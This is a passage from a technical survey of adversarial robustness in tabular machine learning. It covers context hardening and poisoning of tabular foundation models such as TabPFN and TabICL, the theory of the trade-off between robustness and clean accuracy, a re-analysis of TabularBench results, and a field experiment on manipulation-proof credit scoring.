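The best results therefore come from models that were hardened against the same type of attack used to test them, although the test attack had a larger budget. A different search might do more damage, and so might a longer one, since extra MOEVA iterations greatly reduced the undefended models' recall on phishing links.

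Hardening also takes time. With CAPGD, changing TabPFNv2's context took about two hours on the credit data and 5.6 hours on the intensive care data, almost the same time as fine-tuning. CAA needs more computation because of its evolutionary search.

### Comparison with hardened networks

Djilani and colleagues compared the hardened contexts with five adversarially trained neural networks. These are the recalls under CAA, in percent.

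| Model | Credit | Phishing | Intensive care |
|---|---|---|---|
| RLN | 63.0 | 52.3 | 66.6 |
| STG | 13.4 | 89.8 | 45.1 |
| TabNet | 0.0 | 91.8 | 58.5 |
| TabTransformer | 69.9 | 52.9 | 65.2 |
| VIME | 10.2 | 67.8 | 52.3 |
| TabPFNv2, new context | 41.2 | 69.4 | 51.5 |
| TabICL, new context | 39.6 | 75.6 | 54.7 |

A neural network had the highest recall on every dataset. Djilani and colleagues argue that the pretrained models are more consistent, which is true compared with STG, TabNet and VIME. But RLN and TabTransformer never fell below 52%, while both pretrained models fell to about 40% on the credit data.

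Differences in cut-offs complicate the ranking, as they did in TabularBench. On the credit data, the adversarially trained TabTransformer had a clean accuracy of 59.0%, compared with 67.5% for TabPFNv2 with its new context. TabNet had high recall on phishing links because it flagged most links. A fair comparison would set every model to flag the same share of unaltered rows before attacking it.

The paper's introduction reports the credit results differently. It describes an improvement from 9.9% to 41.2%, but the first figure is TabICL's starting point, listed in an appendix, and the second is TabPFNv2's final result. It also lists 81.5% for an adversarially trained STG, although the results table gives 13.4%. The higher figure comes from an earlier version of the paper, which reported the most robust available version of each network. That figure was probably for the STG trained with CTGAN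 rows, which owed most of its high recall to its cut-off.

### Related ways to prepare a model

*When Tabular Foundation Models Meet Strategic Tabular Data* also changes the context, not the weights. It addresses people who adjust their features to get a better decision, as loan applicants might once they know what a lender looks for. The method adds context examples that approximate rows after these adjustments. Adversarial in-context learning instead searches for the most damaging change to each row, whether or not a real applicant would choose it.

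Hardening the weights may work better during pretraining. *Adversarially Pretrained Transformers may be Universally Robust In-Context Learners* proves that a transformer with a single linear layer can be robust on new tasks, using only unaltered examples as context, if it has trained against attacks on many earlier tasks. If this result carried over to TabPFN, the developer could do adversarial training once, and users would not have to harden a context for each dataset. But the proof does not directly apply to TabPFNv2, which has 12 nonlinear layers.

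### Training on difficult datasets

Some papers use "robust" to mean that a model predicts well on many kinds of dataset. In *Robust Tabular Foundation Models*, Peroni, Le and Sheinin (2025) train TabPFNv2 against an adversary that chooses artificial datasets but never alters the rows the model makes predictions for.

1. Try 100 settings of the program that generates the data, such as the number of features, the share of categories and the share of missing values.
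2. For each setting, generate 20 datasets and compare TabPFNv2's loss with the lowest loss among several other models, including XGBoost and random forests.
3. Train TabPFNv2 on new datasets, drawing more of them from settings where it was furthest behind.
4. Repeat the search and the training 30 times.

The comparison in step 2 keeps the adversary from choosing datasets that no model could predict well. Suppose TabPFNv2 has a loss of 0.60 on one kind of dataset and the best alternative has 0.58. On a second kind, TabPFNv2 has a loss of 0.45 and the best alternative has 0.30. Training concentrates on the second kind because TabPFNv2 has more room to improve there.

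The method improved predictions on ordinary data. Peroni and colleagues rescaled AUC to run from 0 to 1 on each dataset. The average rescaled AUC rose from 0.748 to 0.817 on 74 datasets from the TabPertNet collection and from 0.903 to 0.930 on 21 TabArena datasets. Rescaling makes small differences look larger. On a mammography dataset, for example, AUC before rescaling rose from 0.934 to 0.938.

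Despite its name, TabPertNet is an ordinary benchmark, and none of these tests involved an attack on the rows. The results therefore don't show that the new weights would resist manipulation by a dishonest loan applicant. *RAD-TFM* uses the same kind of adversary and also steers the artificial data towards a chosen field. Its use of "robust" doesn't imply resistance to attacks on the rows either.

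### Tolerance of noise

*Noise Immunity in In-Context Tabular Learning* found that TabPFN performs well on flawed data. The paper used artificial datasets in which only two features carried information about the label. The AUC stayed high when random columns raised the total to as many as 512 features, and when up to 128 columns were nonlinear copies of the useful ones. Another test used 6,000 rows with up to 35% of the labels wrong.

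The model's attention helps explain why it can tolerate irrelevant columns but still be vulnerable to small changes in relevant ones. In a dataset with two useful and six random features, the last layer's attention concentrated on the two useful ones, so changing a random column has little effect on the prediction. But an attacker can change a useful column, which the model cannot ignore without losing information it needs.

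Wrong labels can do more harm when an attacker chooses them than when they occur at random. Suppose a prediction depends on an equal vote among 25 similar context rows. If each label has a 35% chance of being wrong, independently of the others, the majority is wrong only about 6% of the time. An attacker who can choose which labels to change can reverse a unanimous vote by changing 13 of them. TabPFN weights the rows unequally, so an attacker may need to change even fewer.

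### Corrupting the context

*A Mechanistic Study of Tabular Foundation Models* showed how much the choice of rows matters on real datasets by corrupting the context in several ways and measuring the average accuracy loss in percentage points.

| Change to the data | TabPFNv2 | TabICLv2 |
|---|---|---|
| Add wrongly labelled rows at the centre of a class | 0.2 | 0.3 |
| Add wrong labels near the boundary between classes | 1.7 | 1.2 |
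| Flip the labels of the most central rows | 3.7 | 3.3 |
| Replace each value with its rank in the column | 8.0 | 10.1 |

The last change keeps the order of the values but removes the distances between them. An income of $8.7 million ends up just one place above the next-largest income. This change hurt both pretrained models more than an ordinary neural network trained on the same altered data, so a data preparation step that looks harmless can matter more than some wrong labels.

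Average accuracy can hide severe damage to the prediction for a single row. *Targeted In-Context Poisoning of Tabular Foundation Models* (2026) added copies of a target row to the context with the wrong label. One or two copies could reverse the prediction for that row, while the same copies with the correct label almost never did. With so few copies, TabPFN was more vulnerable than TabICL. In TabPFN the false label contributes directly to the prediction, but in TabICL the copy must first change the model's internal representation of the target row.

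Nassiri and colleagues found a similar contrast on network intrusion data. Poisoning 10 of 2,000 context rows let most marked attacks through. But when they relabelled hostile traffic as harmless at a rate of 10%, without choosing rows for a particular target, TabPFN-2.5 was still 99.6% accurate and TabICL 99.2%. At 20%, TabPFN-2.5 was 98.9% accurate, while TabICL fell to 88.2% and varied widely between runs. Filling up to a fifth of the context with genuine, correctly labelled rows from near the class boundary caused no systematic loss of accuracy.

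Hardening a context does not replace controlling who can add or edit its rows. Djilani and colleagues believe their method could also help against poisoned contexts, but they tested it only against changes to the row being predicted.

### Which versions the evidence covers

Results for the two defences cover only TabPFNv2 and the original TabICL, and Peroni and colleagues also started from TabPFNv2. The newer TabPFN-2.5 appears in the intrusion tests but not in the defence experiments. According to its technical report, *TabPFN-2.5* (2025), it handles up to 50,000 rows and 2,000 features.

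Prior Labs, which develops TabPFN, lists two later generations in its *Changelog* (2026). TabPFN-3, released in May 2026, accepts up to a million rows. TabPFN-3.5, the current version, followed in September and accepts up to 20,000 features. The botnet data, with 756 features, would now be narrow enough to test, but the malware data, with 24,222, would still be too wide.

A larger context could let a lender include many more examples of altered applications, but it could also make adversarial in-context learning too slow, because the method attacks the context rows repeatedly. A million-row context has 100 times as many rows as the largest one that Djilani and colleagues hardened, so a practical version of the method would probably have to alter only a small selection of rows.

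## Why robustness can cost clean accuracy

Several of the hardened models described so far made more mistakes on unaltered rows than the models they replaced. The reason is easiest to see in a linear model, where a formula gives the worst perturbation without a search.

### A penalty inside the loss

Write the label y as +1 or −1. The *margin* is y(w·x + b), the label times the model's score, and it is positive when the prediction is correct. The logistic loss is log(1 + exp(−margin)). Under an L∞ budget, an attacker can lower the margin by at most ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights (the dual norm used in the earlier logistic example). The loss rises whenever the margin falls, so the attack that lowers the margin most also does the most harm. The loss under attack is

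log(1 + exp(−y(w·x + b) + ε‖w‖₁)).

With squared error, the attack adds the same amount to the size of the existing error:

(|y − w·x − b| + ε‖w‖₁)².

*Regularization properties of adversarially-trained linear regression* (Ribeiro, Bach and colleagues, 2023) proves both results for any norm. In each case the loss grows with the weights, much as it does in two standard methods for preventing overfitting. *Lasso* adds a multiple of ‖w‖₁ to the average squared error, and *ridge regression* adds a multiple of the sum of squared weights. On data from 442 diabetes patients, L∞ adversarial training and Lasso gave almost identical weights across a wide range of settings. L2 adversarial training behaved more like ridge regression.

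L∞ training can set a weight to exactly zero. Suppose a feature has zero weight and we give it a small positive weight h. Each row's margin changes by h times the label y times the feature's value, but the attack reduces the margin by a further εh, where ε is the attack budget. The new weight lowers the training loss only if the average of y times the feature's value, counting uncertain and misclassified rows more heavily, is larger than ε. Training therefore drops features whose average is below ε, even if they point towards the correct class.

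In the earlier logistic example, the adversarial penalty ε‖w‖₁ was 0.2 × 2.4 = 0.48. Unlike Lasso's penalty, its effect on the loss depends on the row.

| Margin | Loss, unaltered | Loss under attack | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.007 | 0.011 | 0.004 |
| 0.4 | 0.51 | 0.73 | 0.22 |
| −5 | 5.01 | 5.48 | 0.48 |

Lasso would add the same penalty for every row, whereas the adversarial penalty almost disappears for rows that the model classifies confidently and correctly. The adversarial penalty therefore matters most when many rows lie near the decision boundary or on the wrong side of it.

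A support vector machine is a linear classifier trained on the loss max(0, 1 − margin). *Robustness and Regularization of Support Vector Machines* (Xu, Caramanis and Mannor, 2008) shows that adding c times the length of w to the total loss is exactly equivalent to training against a different kind of attacker, who can move the training rows by a total L2 distance of up to c. This holds if no linear classifier separates the classes in the training rows. Every linear classifier then misclassifies at least one row, and the attacker can do the most damage by moving only that row.

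Adversarial training gives every row its own perturbation budget, so with 10,000 rows the total disturbance can be 10,000 times as large as under a single budget shared by all rows. An ordinary regularization penalty provides some robustness, but against a much weaker attacker.

### One strong feature and a hundred weak ones

Tsipras, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Robustness May Be at Odds with Accuracy*, constructed an example in which the most accurate model is not robust. In a version with specific numbers, two classes, +1 and −1, are equally common. One strong feature equals the class 90% of the time and its opposite otherwise. Each of 100 weak features is normally distributed with a variance of 1 and a mean of 0.2 for class +1 and −0.2 for class −1.

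A single weak feature predicts the right class only 58% of the time. But the average of all 100 has a mean of 0.2 and a standard deviation of 0.1, so it is right 97.7% of the time. An attacker who shifts every feature by 0.4 can move that mean to −0.2, which cuts accuracy to 2.3%. The strong feature is always +1 or −1, so a shift of 0.4 cannot change its sign.

| L∞ budget | Accuracy of the weak features' average | Accuracy of the strong feature |
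|---|---|---|
| 0 | 97.7% | 90% |
| 0.05 | 93.3% | 90% |
| 0.1 | 84.1% | 90% |
| 0.2 | 50.0% | 90% |
| 0.4 | 2.3% | 90% |

Relying on the strong feature lowers clean accuracy by 7.7 points compared with using the average. The best model for unaltered rows would combine all 101 features and reach 98.8%, which is 8.8 points higher than the strong feature alone. For budgets below about 0.07, however, the average is the better choice even under attack.

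Under the rule for dropping features, adversarially trained logistic regression gives every weak feature zero weight once the budget reaches 0.2, because each points towards the class by 0.2 on average. The strong feature's average is 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8, so at a budget of 0.8 the model drops that too and gives every row the same score. At that budget, the sign of the strong feature would still predict the class correctly 90% of the time, since reversing it takes a shift of more than 1. Training with too large a budget can therefore produce a useless model even when a robust one exists.

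Neither a more complex model nor more training data could avoid the trade-off, because it applies to every possible classifier. Take a row from class +1 whose strong feature is right. After a shift of 0.4, its weak features look like those of class −1, so the row looks like an unaltered row from class −1 whose strong feature is wrong. Any classifier must treat the two alike, and rows of the first kind are nine times as common. Tsipras and colleagues prove that a classifier with a clean error of δ therefore has a robust accuracy of at most 9δ. A clean accuracy of 97.7% allows a robust accuracy of at most 20%, and 95% allows at most 45%. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a work on the theory of deep learning, still explains the trade-off with weak features of this kind.

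In a real table, though, few attackers could shift 100 features at once. If domain constraints let attackers change only ten of the weak features, a shift of 0.4 in each would lower the average's mean from 0.2 to 0.16. The average would still be 94.5% accurate, better than the strong feature. An L2 budget of 0.4 across all 100 features has the same effect.

*Disentangling Adversarial Robustness and Generalization* (2018) raises another objection, that the shift doesn't produce proper adversarial examples. Consider a row whose strong feature points to one class while its weak features average 0.2 towards the other. Only about 0.3% of unaltered rows like this belong to the class the strong feature indicates, so a model that follows the weak features gives the best available answer. For a borrower, that answer is misleading only if the weak features were falsified rather than really improved.

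### When the classes are far enough apart

Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020), in *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, argue that the trade-off is not inherent in many real tasks. Suppose any two possible rows from different classes are more than 2ε apart, and an attacker can move a row by at most ε. A moved row is then closer to its original position than to any possible row of another class. A classifier that predicts the class of the nearest possible row is therefore right on every row, with or without an attack.

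Yang and colleagues checked this condition on four image datasets. In CIFAR-10, the two closest training images with different labels are 0.212 apart in L∞ distance, and the usual attack budget is 0.031. The condition fails in the strong-and-weak example because the classes overlap. The strong feature is sometimes wrong, and a normally distributed feature can take any value.

They therefore attribute the observed loss of clean accuracy to training methods, particularly to how poorly the trained networks perform on new data. Their adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network correctly classified 93% of its training images under attack, but only 44% of new ones. *Dropout*, which switches off random parts of a network during training, reduced the problem. On photographs of house numbers, it raised the clean accuracy of a TRADES network from 91.9% to 94.1% and its accuracy under a ten-step PGD attack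 from 54.4% to 62.4%.

Tabular datasets are less promising. *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation* (Moshkovitz, Yang and Chaudhuri, 2021) measured the gap between classes in 13 of them, with every feature scaled from 0 to 1. Where classes overlapped, the paper first removed the fewest rows needed to separate them.

| Dataset | Rows removed | Smallest remaining gap (L∞) |
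|---|---|---|
| FICO credit data, yes-or-no features | 21% | 1 |
| COMPAS reoffending data, yes-or-no features | 32% | 1 |
| Bank marketing, some numerical features | 0% | 0.0004 |
| Diabetes | 0% | 0.11 |
| Breast cancer | 0% | 0.11 |

In the FICO data, many applicants with identical entries had different outcomes, so no model could classify more than 79% of those rows correctly, even without an attack. Converting numbers into yes-or-no features made some of these entries identical.

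The numerical datasets pass the test too easily, because two people rarely have identical measurements and a finite sample can therefore have a gap even if the classes themselves overlap. The gap of 0.11 in the diabetes data is large enough for a budget of 0.05, but on what appear to be the same data, the most robust boosted trees described earlier misclassified 35.7% of new rows under that budget. A classifier can fit every patient in the sample and still misclassify a new one who resembles patients from both classes.

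Borrowers who default and borrowers who repay almost certainly overlap in their features, because two people can submit identical applications and, by chance, only one of them defaults. The separation argument therefore doesn't show that a lender can gain robustness without losing clean accuracy.

### When overlap has a cost

*Certified Robust Accuracy of Neural Networks Are Bounded due to Bayes Errors* (2024) shows that overlap between classes limits how robust any model can be. But it does not always reduce clean accuracy.

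Suppose a lender uses one risk score. Within each group of borrowers, the score is normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, and its mean is 0 for those who repay and 2 for those who default. If the groups are the same size, the most accurate threshold is 1. When an attacker can move any score by up to ε toward the wrong decision, the best threshold is still 1, by symmetry. The attack causes more errors, but preparing for it does not reduce accuracy on unaltered rows.

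The result changes if only 20% of borrowers default. The threshold that gives the most correct predictions under attack is then

1 + log(4) / (2 − 2ε),

which rises with the budget.

| Budget | Best threshold | Defaulters caught, unaltered rows | Loss of clean accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.69 | 62% | none |
| 0.1 | 1.77 | 59% | 0.04 points |
| 0.25 | 1.92 | 53% | 0.4 points |
| 0.5 | 2.39 | 35% | 2.5 points |

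As the attack makes the score less informative, predicting the more common outcome becomes safer. At the largest budget, clean accuracy falls only from 88.8% to 86.3%, but the model misses many more defaulters. This is a mild form of the collapse described earlier, in which a network predicted repayment for everyone.

The loss of clean accuracy also grows much faster than the budget. Increasing the budget from 0.1 to 0.5 makes the loss more than 50 times as large. Moving the threshold slightly away from its most accurate value barely reduces accuracy, because the model gains almost as many correct predictions as it loses.

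The loss of clean accuracy also depends on who is assumed to alter their scores. If only defaulters do so, by up to 0.5, the best threshold is 1.67, close to the original 1.69, so the model in this example loses almost no clean accuracy. Training against changes that honest borrowers have no reason to make can reduce accuracy unnecessarily.

### How the amount of data changes the cost

*Precise Tradeoffs in Adversarial Training for Linear Regression* (Javanmard, Soltanolkotabi and Hassani, 2020) derives how the trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy depends on sample size. It assumes that the features are independent and normally distributed, and that the attacker's changes are limited in L2 norm.

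With unlimited data, the most robust linear model multiplies every true weight by the same factor below 1. Suppose half the variation in the outcome is noise and an attacker can move each row by up to 0.5 standard deviations. Their formulas then give a factor of about 0.52. In units of the noise variance, squared error rises from 1.00 to 1.23 on clean rows and falls from 2.05 to 1.76 under attack. More data cannot remove the extra error on clean rows, because the robust model shrinks the weights by design, which makes them wrong for unaltered rows.

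With little data, smaller weights can improve clean predictions. Suppose a feature's true weight is 0.2, and an unbiased estimate from n rows has an average squared error of 1/n. Halving the estimate cuts that error to 1/(4n) but adds an error of 0.1² = 0.01, which stays the same however many rows there are.

| Rows | Squared error of the estimate | After halving it |
|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.0400 | 0.0200 |
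| 100 | 0.0100 | 0.0125 |
| 2,500 | 0.0004 | 0.0101 |

Halving helps with fewer than 75 rows and hurts with more. Javanmard and colleagues found the same pattern in full adversarial training. When there were fewer rows than features, small and moderate budgets lowered the error on clean data. With ten rows per feature, a small budget made almost no difference, and larger ones quickly raised the error. Tsipras and colleagues similarly found that adversarial training of neural networks that classified handwritten digits raised clean accuracy when there were few training images and lowered it when there were many.

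A modeller who only wants to prevent overfitting can reduce the perturbation budget used in training as data accumulate. *Kernel Learning with Adversarial Features* (Ribeiro, Vävinggren and colleagues, 2025) explains that a budget proportional to 1/√n, where n is the number of rows, lets the estimates converge on the truth, unlike a fixed budget. Going from 1,000 rows to 100,000 would cut such a budget to a tenth. But a fraudster's ability to falsify an application does not shrink when the bank collects more data, so a bank that trains against the fraudster has to keep accepting the loss of clean accuracy.

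A budget chosen to prevent overfitting can work well without much tuning. Ribeiro, Schön and colleagues (2024), in *Efficient Optimization Algorithms for Linear Adversarial Training*, predicted a trait of 504 wheat lines from their genomes. A linear model trained adversarially with a default budget explained 35% of the variation, and a Lasso tuned by repeated testing on held-out data explained 38%. The uncertainty ranges overlapped widely.

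When features outnumber rows, as they do in genetics, a linear model trained with a small adversarial budget may still fit its training data perfectly. Ribeiro and colleagues proved in their 2023 paper that, below a certain budget, adversarial training produces the smallest weights that reproduce every training outcome exactly. The fit changes abruptly once the budget passes that threshold.

### What flexible models can and cannot fix

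Some of the loss in clean accuracy arises because a model is too simple to be both accurate and robust. Morris, Murray and Stinson (2026), in *On the tradeoff between robustness and geometric accuracy in adversarial training*, studied classifiers that can draw a boundary of any shape, and compared the most robust boundary with the most accurate one for unaltered rows. The distance between the two is at most a constant times ε if the most accurate boundary is smooth, and at most a constant times √ε if it has corners. The proof allows overlapping classes, so it covers cases such as loan defaults that the separation argument does not.

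The risk-score example fits this result, since its threshold moves roughly in proportion to the budget when the budget is small. But the guarantee is not very informative for large budgets. In the strong-and-weak example, the budget of 0.4 is twice the average shift of a weak feature towards its class, and no boundary of any shape can be robust without losing clean accuracy.

The guarantee also requires a number of rows that grows like 1/ε^(Cd), where d is the number of features and C is between 1.5 and 3. With C = 2 and a budget ε of 0.1, that is about ten billion rows for five features and about 10⁵⁶ for 28. These numbers are sufficient for the proof, and real data with a simpler structure may need far fewer. Still, a bank can't conclude from the theorem that a flexible network trained on a million loans would come close to the ideal boundary.

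Other work points to model size and data. *The Price of Robustness* (2026) concludes that classifiers with stable predictions need many more parameters than they would need just to fit the data. *Intriguing Properties of Robust Classification* (2024) argues that robust classifiers can perform well on new data but are hard to learn, and emphasizes the role of the amount of training data.

Pretrained models that learn from context also face this trade-off. *Adversarially Trained Linear Transformers Are Optimal Robust In-Context Learners for Gaussian Mixtures* (2026) proves that, except in a special case, adversarial training leaves such a model's clean error above the minimum by a fixed amount, even with unlimited data. The proof covers simplified transformers, so it does not show how much clean accuracy TabPFN or TabICL would lose.

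### Predicting the cost for a particular table

Making a model robust need not reduce its accuracy by more than removing every feature an attacker can change would. Kireev and colleagues measured that loss in the experiments described earlier.

The actual cost may be well below the ceiling. These conditions help to predict where it will fall.

| Condition | Little or no cost | Large cost |
|---|---|---|
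| Source of the model's accuracy | Fixed features, or a few strong ones | Many weak features that an attacker can change together |
| Size of the budget | Small compared with the differences between classes | Similar to those differences, or larger |
| Rows near the boundary | Few | Many |
| Class sizes | Similar | Very unequal |
| Rows per feature | Few, so smaller weights may even improve clean accuracy | Many, so there is little overfitting to reduce |

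The Lending Club data have overlapping outcomes, unequal classes and many rows per feature, which are several of the conditions for a large loss of clean accuracy. But a robust model can keep using the many inputs that the lender controls. The loss should therefore depend heavily on how much of the model's accuracy comes from what applicants report about themselves.

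## Measuring the accuracy cost and choosing a training budget

Theory can suggest when robustness will reduce accuracy on unaltered rows, but measuring the reduction requires experiments. Feedzai's loss of 4% to 7% came from a tree ensemble. The largest comparison for neural networks is TabularBench, with results from June 2024. For it, Simonetto and colleagues trained five networks on each of five datasets, with and without adversarial training, and attacked them all with CAA.

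In 2025 Djilani and colleagues attacked the same five types of hardened network on the phishing data and got results within four percentage points of the originals. Their group includes Simonetto, however, and no independent group seems to have repeated the comparison.

### Recall reported as accuracy

The benchmark's main results table lists each network's "ID accuracy" (in-distribution, meaning on unaltered rows). The figure is actually recall on the critical class, the only class that Simonetto and colleagues attack.

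Accuracy and recall can differ greatly. The main table lists 0.2% as the accuracy of the adversarially trained TabNet on botnet data, but the appendix gives 0.2% as its recall and 99.3% as its accuracy. Only 0.7% of the traffic comes from botnets, so a network that flags almost nothing is nearly always right. On the credit data, the 66.4% to 69.5% listed for the ordinarily trained networks are also recalls, and their accuracies are between 63.3% and 65.6%.

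Recall doesn't account for false alarms, so it is a poor measure of how much performance a model loses when it is made robust. The appendix also reports accuracy, precision, AUC and MCC.

### Phishing links

Each cell below gives the figure for standard training first, then the figure for adversarial training. The false-alarm rate is the share of legitimate links that the network flags as phishing. It can be calculated from the published recall and precision because half of the links are phishing.

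| Network | Accuracy (%) | Recall (%) | False-alarm rate (%) | MCC | Recall under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLN | 94.5 → 93.3 | 94.6 → 95.3 | 5.5 → 8.6 | 0.89 → 0.87 | 10.8 → 56.2 |
| TabTransformer | 94.0 → 93.1 | 93.7 → 94.1 | 5.7 → 7.9 | 0.88 → 0.86 | 8.9 → 56.7 |
| VIME | 92.8 → 92.5 | 92.7 → 93.4 | 7.1 → 8.5 | 0.86 → 0.85 | 49.5 → 69.8 |
| STG | 92.0 → 86.2 | 93.4 → 94.3 | 9.5 → 21.8 | 0.84 → 0.73 | 58.0 → 90.0 |
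| TabNet | 94.6 → 70.0 | 93.7 → 99.4 | 4.5 → 59.4 | 0.89 → 0.50 | 11.0 → 91.8 |

Adversarial training lowered the accuracy and MCC of all five networks on unaltered links, because each network flagged more legitimate links. Recall on these links rose for all five, so the main results table does not show the decline.

RLN, TabTransformer and VIME lost little accuracy compared with the recall they gained under attack. RLN lost 1.2 points of accuracy and gained 45 points of recall under attack. VIME's loss of 0.3 points is about nine of the roughly 2,860 test links, too few to show that adversarial training reduced its accuracy. Simonetto and colleagues repeated the attacks with five random seeds, but clean recall is identical across the seeds, so they seem to have trained each network only once. Retraining with another seed could easily change accuracy by a few tenths of a point.

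STG became much more robust, but its false-alarm rate more than doubled. TabNet has the highest recall with or without an attack, but it is the least useful network in the table because it flags most links, including 59% of the legitimate ones.

TabNet's AUC fell only from 0.986 to 0.947, so it still ranks phishing links above legitimate ones most of the time. Much of its 25-point accuracy loss therefore comes from a badly placed cut-off. A stricter cut-off would reduce false alarms but would also lower recall under attack, and the benchmark does not show by how much.

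### Loans

The next table makes the same comparison for the credit data.

| Network | Accuracy (%) | Recall (%) | Borrowers flagged (%) | AUC | Recall under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 63.3 → 59.0 | 69.9 → 73.8 | 45 → 51 | 0.717 → 0.711 | 7.9 → 70.3 |
| RLN | 64.1 → 62.8 | 68.5 → 69.3 | 43 → 45 | 0.719 → 0.716 | 0.0 → 63.0 |
| VIME | 64.5 → 65.1 | 67.1 → 65.7 | 42 → 41 | 0.714 → 0.713 | 2.4 → 10.4 |
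| STG | 64.6 → 78.8 | 66.0 → 17.2 | 42 → 8 | 0.709 → 0.679 | 53.6 → 12.1 |
| TabNet | 65.6 → 79.9 | 66.8 → 0.0 | 41 → 0 | 0.722 → 0.656 | 0.4 → 0.0 |

TabTransformer's recall on ordinary borrowers rose from 69.9% to 73.8%, but its accuracy fell by 4.3 points because it flagged over half of them. Its AUC barely changed, so it ranks borrowers almost as well as before. These losses are small compared with the rise in recall under attack from 7.9% to 70.3%.

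Accuracy is misleading in the opposite direction for STG and TabNet. The hardened TabNet has the highest accuracy in the table because it has collapsed and flags nobody. Its AUC of 0.656 shows that its scores still carry some information about who will default, but they all fall on the same side of the cut-off. A lender could lower the cut-off and test the network again before discarding it.

Simonetto and colleagues write that adversarial training improves robustness in every case, but STG's recall under attack fell from 53.6% to 12.1% after adversarial training. The cut-off again explains most of the change. Under attack, both versions of STG still caught about four-fifths of the defaulters they had caught before it, but the adversarially trained version had caught far fewer.

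### Intensive care, botnets and malware

In the intensive-care data, about 9% of patients died, and these patients are the critical class.

| Network | Accuracy (%) | Recall (%) | MCC | Recall under attack (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TabTransformer | 81.0 → 79.4 | 75.5 → 77.2 | 0.38 → 0.37 | 45.9 → 65.1 |
| RLN | 79.6 → 78.9 | 77.4 → 77.9 | 0.38 → 0.37 | 60.9 → 66.6 |
| VIME | 82.3 → 81.7 | 72.1 → 72.0 | 0.38 → 0.38 | 50.3 → 52.1 |
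| STG | 78.2 → 87.5 | 77.6 → 62.7 | 0.36 → 0.42 | 63.8 → 45.2 |
| TabNet | 77.7 → 10.4 | 79.6 → 98.4 | 0.37 → 0.00 | 5.3 → 58.4 |

Two of these figures differ between the benchmark's tables. The main table lists the ordinarily trained STG's recall under attack as 50.3%, which is probably a copying error because VIME's figure beside it is the same. The detailed results list 63.8%, and Djilani and colleagues' later measurement of 63.6% supports that figure. The appendix lists the hardened TabNet's recall as 75.0%, but only 98.4% is consistent with that model's accuracy and precision.

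Adversarial training raised TabTransformer's recall under attack by 19 points and lowered its accuracy by 1.6 points. It raised VIME's recall by less than two points and lowered its accuracy by 0.6 points, which is hardly worthwhile. The adversarially trained TabNet flags 98% of patients, so a hospital could not use it for triage.

The STG results show that even MCC depends on the cut-off. Adversarial training raised the network's accuracy and MCC but lowered its recall by 15 points and left its AUC almost unchanged, at 0.865. The network ranks patients about as well as before but flags 15% of them instead of 27%. Judged by MCC alone, the network improved, although it now misses more of the patients who die.

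Adversarial training can also improve robustness with almost no loss of accuracy. On the botnet data, VIME's large gain in recall under attack, described earlier, came with no change in accuracy or MCC. On the malware data, there was little to gain, since every network with ordinary training already had a recall of at least 93% under attack. Adversarial training lowered VIME's recall there from 95% to 92%.

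### Why clean and robust performance seem to rise together

The correlation between clean and robust performance on the credit data is 0.15 after standard training and 0.76 after adversarial training. This seems to contradict a trade-off, because it suggests that the most robust models also perform best on unaltered rows.

The first correlation is low because robustness after standard training depended mainly on the type of network. RLN, TabNet and VIME had a recall of at most 2.4% under attack, regardless of their clean recall, while the versions of STG had between 22% and 60%.

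Adversarial training kept most models' recall under attack close to their clean recall, so both mainly reflected how many borrowers a model flagged. The detailed results reproduce the 0.76 correlation with 29 models: RLN, STG, TabTransformer and VIME, each trained once without added rows and once with each of six kinds of added rows, plus one TabNet. For these models, the correlation depends on how we measure clean performance.

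| Measure of clean performance | Correlation with recall under attack |
|---|---|
| Recall on defaulters | 0.76 |
| Accuracy | −0.76 |
| AUC | 0.36 |

The negative correlation with accuracy is no better as evidence of a trade-off, because flagging more borrowers lowers accuracy when most of them repay. Measuring clean performance by AUC avoids this problem, since AUC doesn't depend on how many borrowers a model flags. The correlation with AUC falls almost to zero without the one TabNet model, which predicts barely better than chance (MCC 0.02). The credit results therefore don't show that robust models rank ordinary borrowers better or worse.

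### Decision rules for people who adapt

A program alters the rows in TabularBench, but in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020) tested prediction rules on people who could earn money by changing their behaviour. They recruited 1,557 smartphone owners in Kenya, who installed an app that recorded how they used their phones. The app imitated the apps of Kenyan lenders that base credit scores on phone use. Financial regulations ruled out real loans, so the app predicted characteristics such as income and paid participants according to the prediction.

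The experiment had four stages.

1. In control weeks, participants received a fixed payment, and the app recorded their normal behaviour.
2. In other weeks, the app paid for one randomly chosen behaviour, such as 12 shillings for each incoming call. The responses showed how hard each behaviour was to change.
3. The researchers built a standard rule, using Lasso, and a robust rule that anticipated people's responses. Each was a linear formula with up to three behaviours.
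4. In the final weeks, the app offered up to 1,000 shillings (about $10) to participants it classified as, for example, high earners. It assigned the two rules at random and showed the formula only to some participants.

Participants who saw the formula also got a calculator with sliders that showed what they would earn by changing each behaviour (Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight, 2026, *Manipulation-Robust Prediction*, appendix). Nobody who had seen the formula for a characteristic later received a secret rule for it.

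The robust rule assumes that each person weighs the payment against the effort. If a rule pays β for each unit of a behaviour, and a change of d units costs the person ½cd², the best change is

d = β / c.

The standard income rule deducted 0.395 cents for each text sent, and the estimated c for texts was 0.035. The model therefore predicts that a typical participant would send about 11 fewer texts a week. For outgoing calls, the rule paid 0.625 cents, but c was 0.591, so the predicted change is only one extra call.

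With several behaviours, the robust rule chooses its constant α and weights β to minimise the average of

(y − α − β·(x + C⁻¹β))²,

where y is the correct payment, x is the person's normal behaviour and C contains the costs of change. In the income rule, this cut the weight on outgoing texts from −0.395 to −0.107 but reduced the weight on outgoing calls only from 0.625 to 0.542.

The table gives each rule's typical error (root mean squared error, in dollars) across income, intelligence and phone activity. The average payment was about $3.

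| Situation | Standard rule | Robust rule |
|---|---|---|
| No reason to adapt | 3.70 | 3.75 |
| Payment offered, formula secret | 4.00 | 3.80 |
| Payment offered, formula disclosed | 4.93 | 4.31 |

The robust rule's error was five cents higher than the standard rule's when participants had no reason to adapt, and 62 cents lower when they knew the formula. For income alone, both rules had an error of $3.55 on normal behaviour. When participants knew the formula, the error was $3.87 for the standard rule and $3.66 for the robust one.

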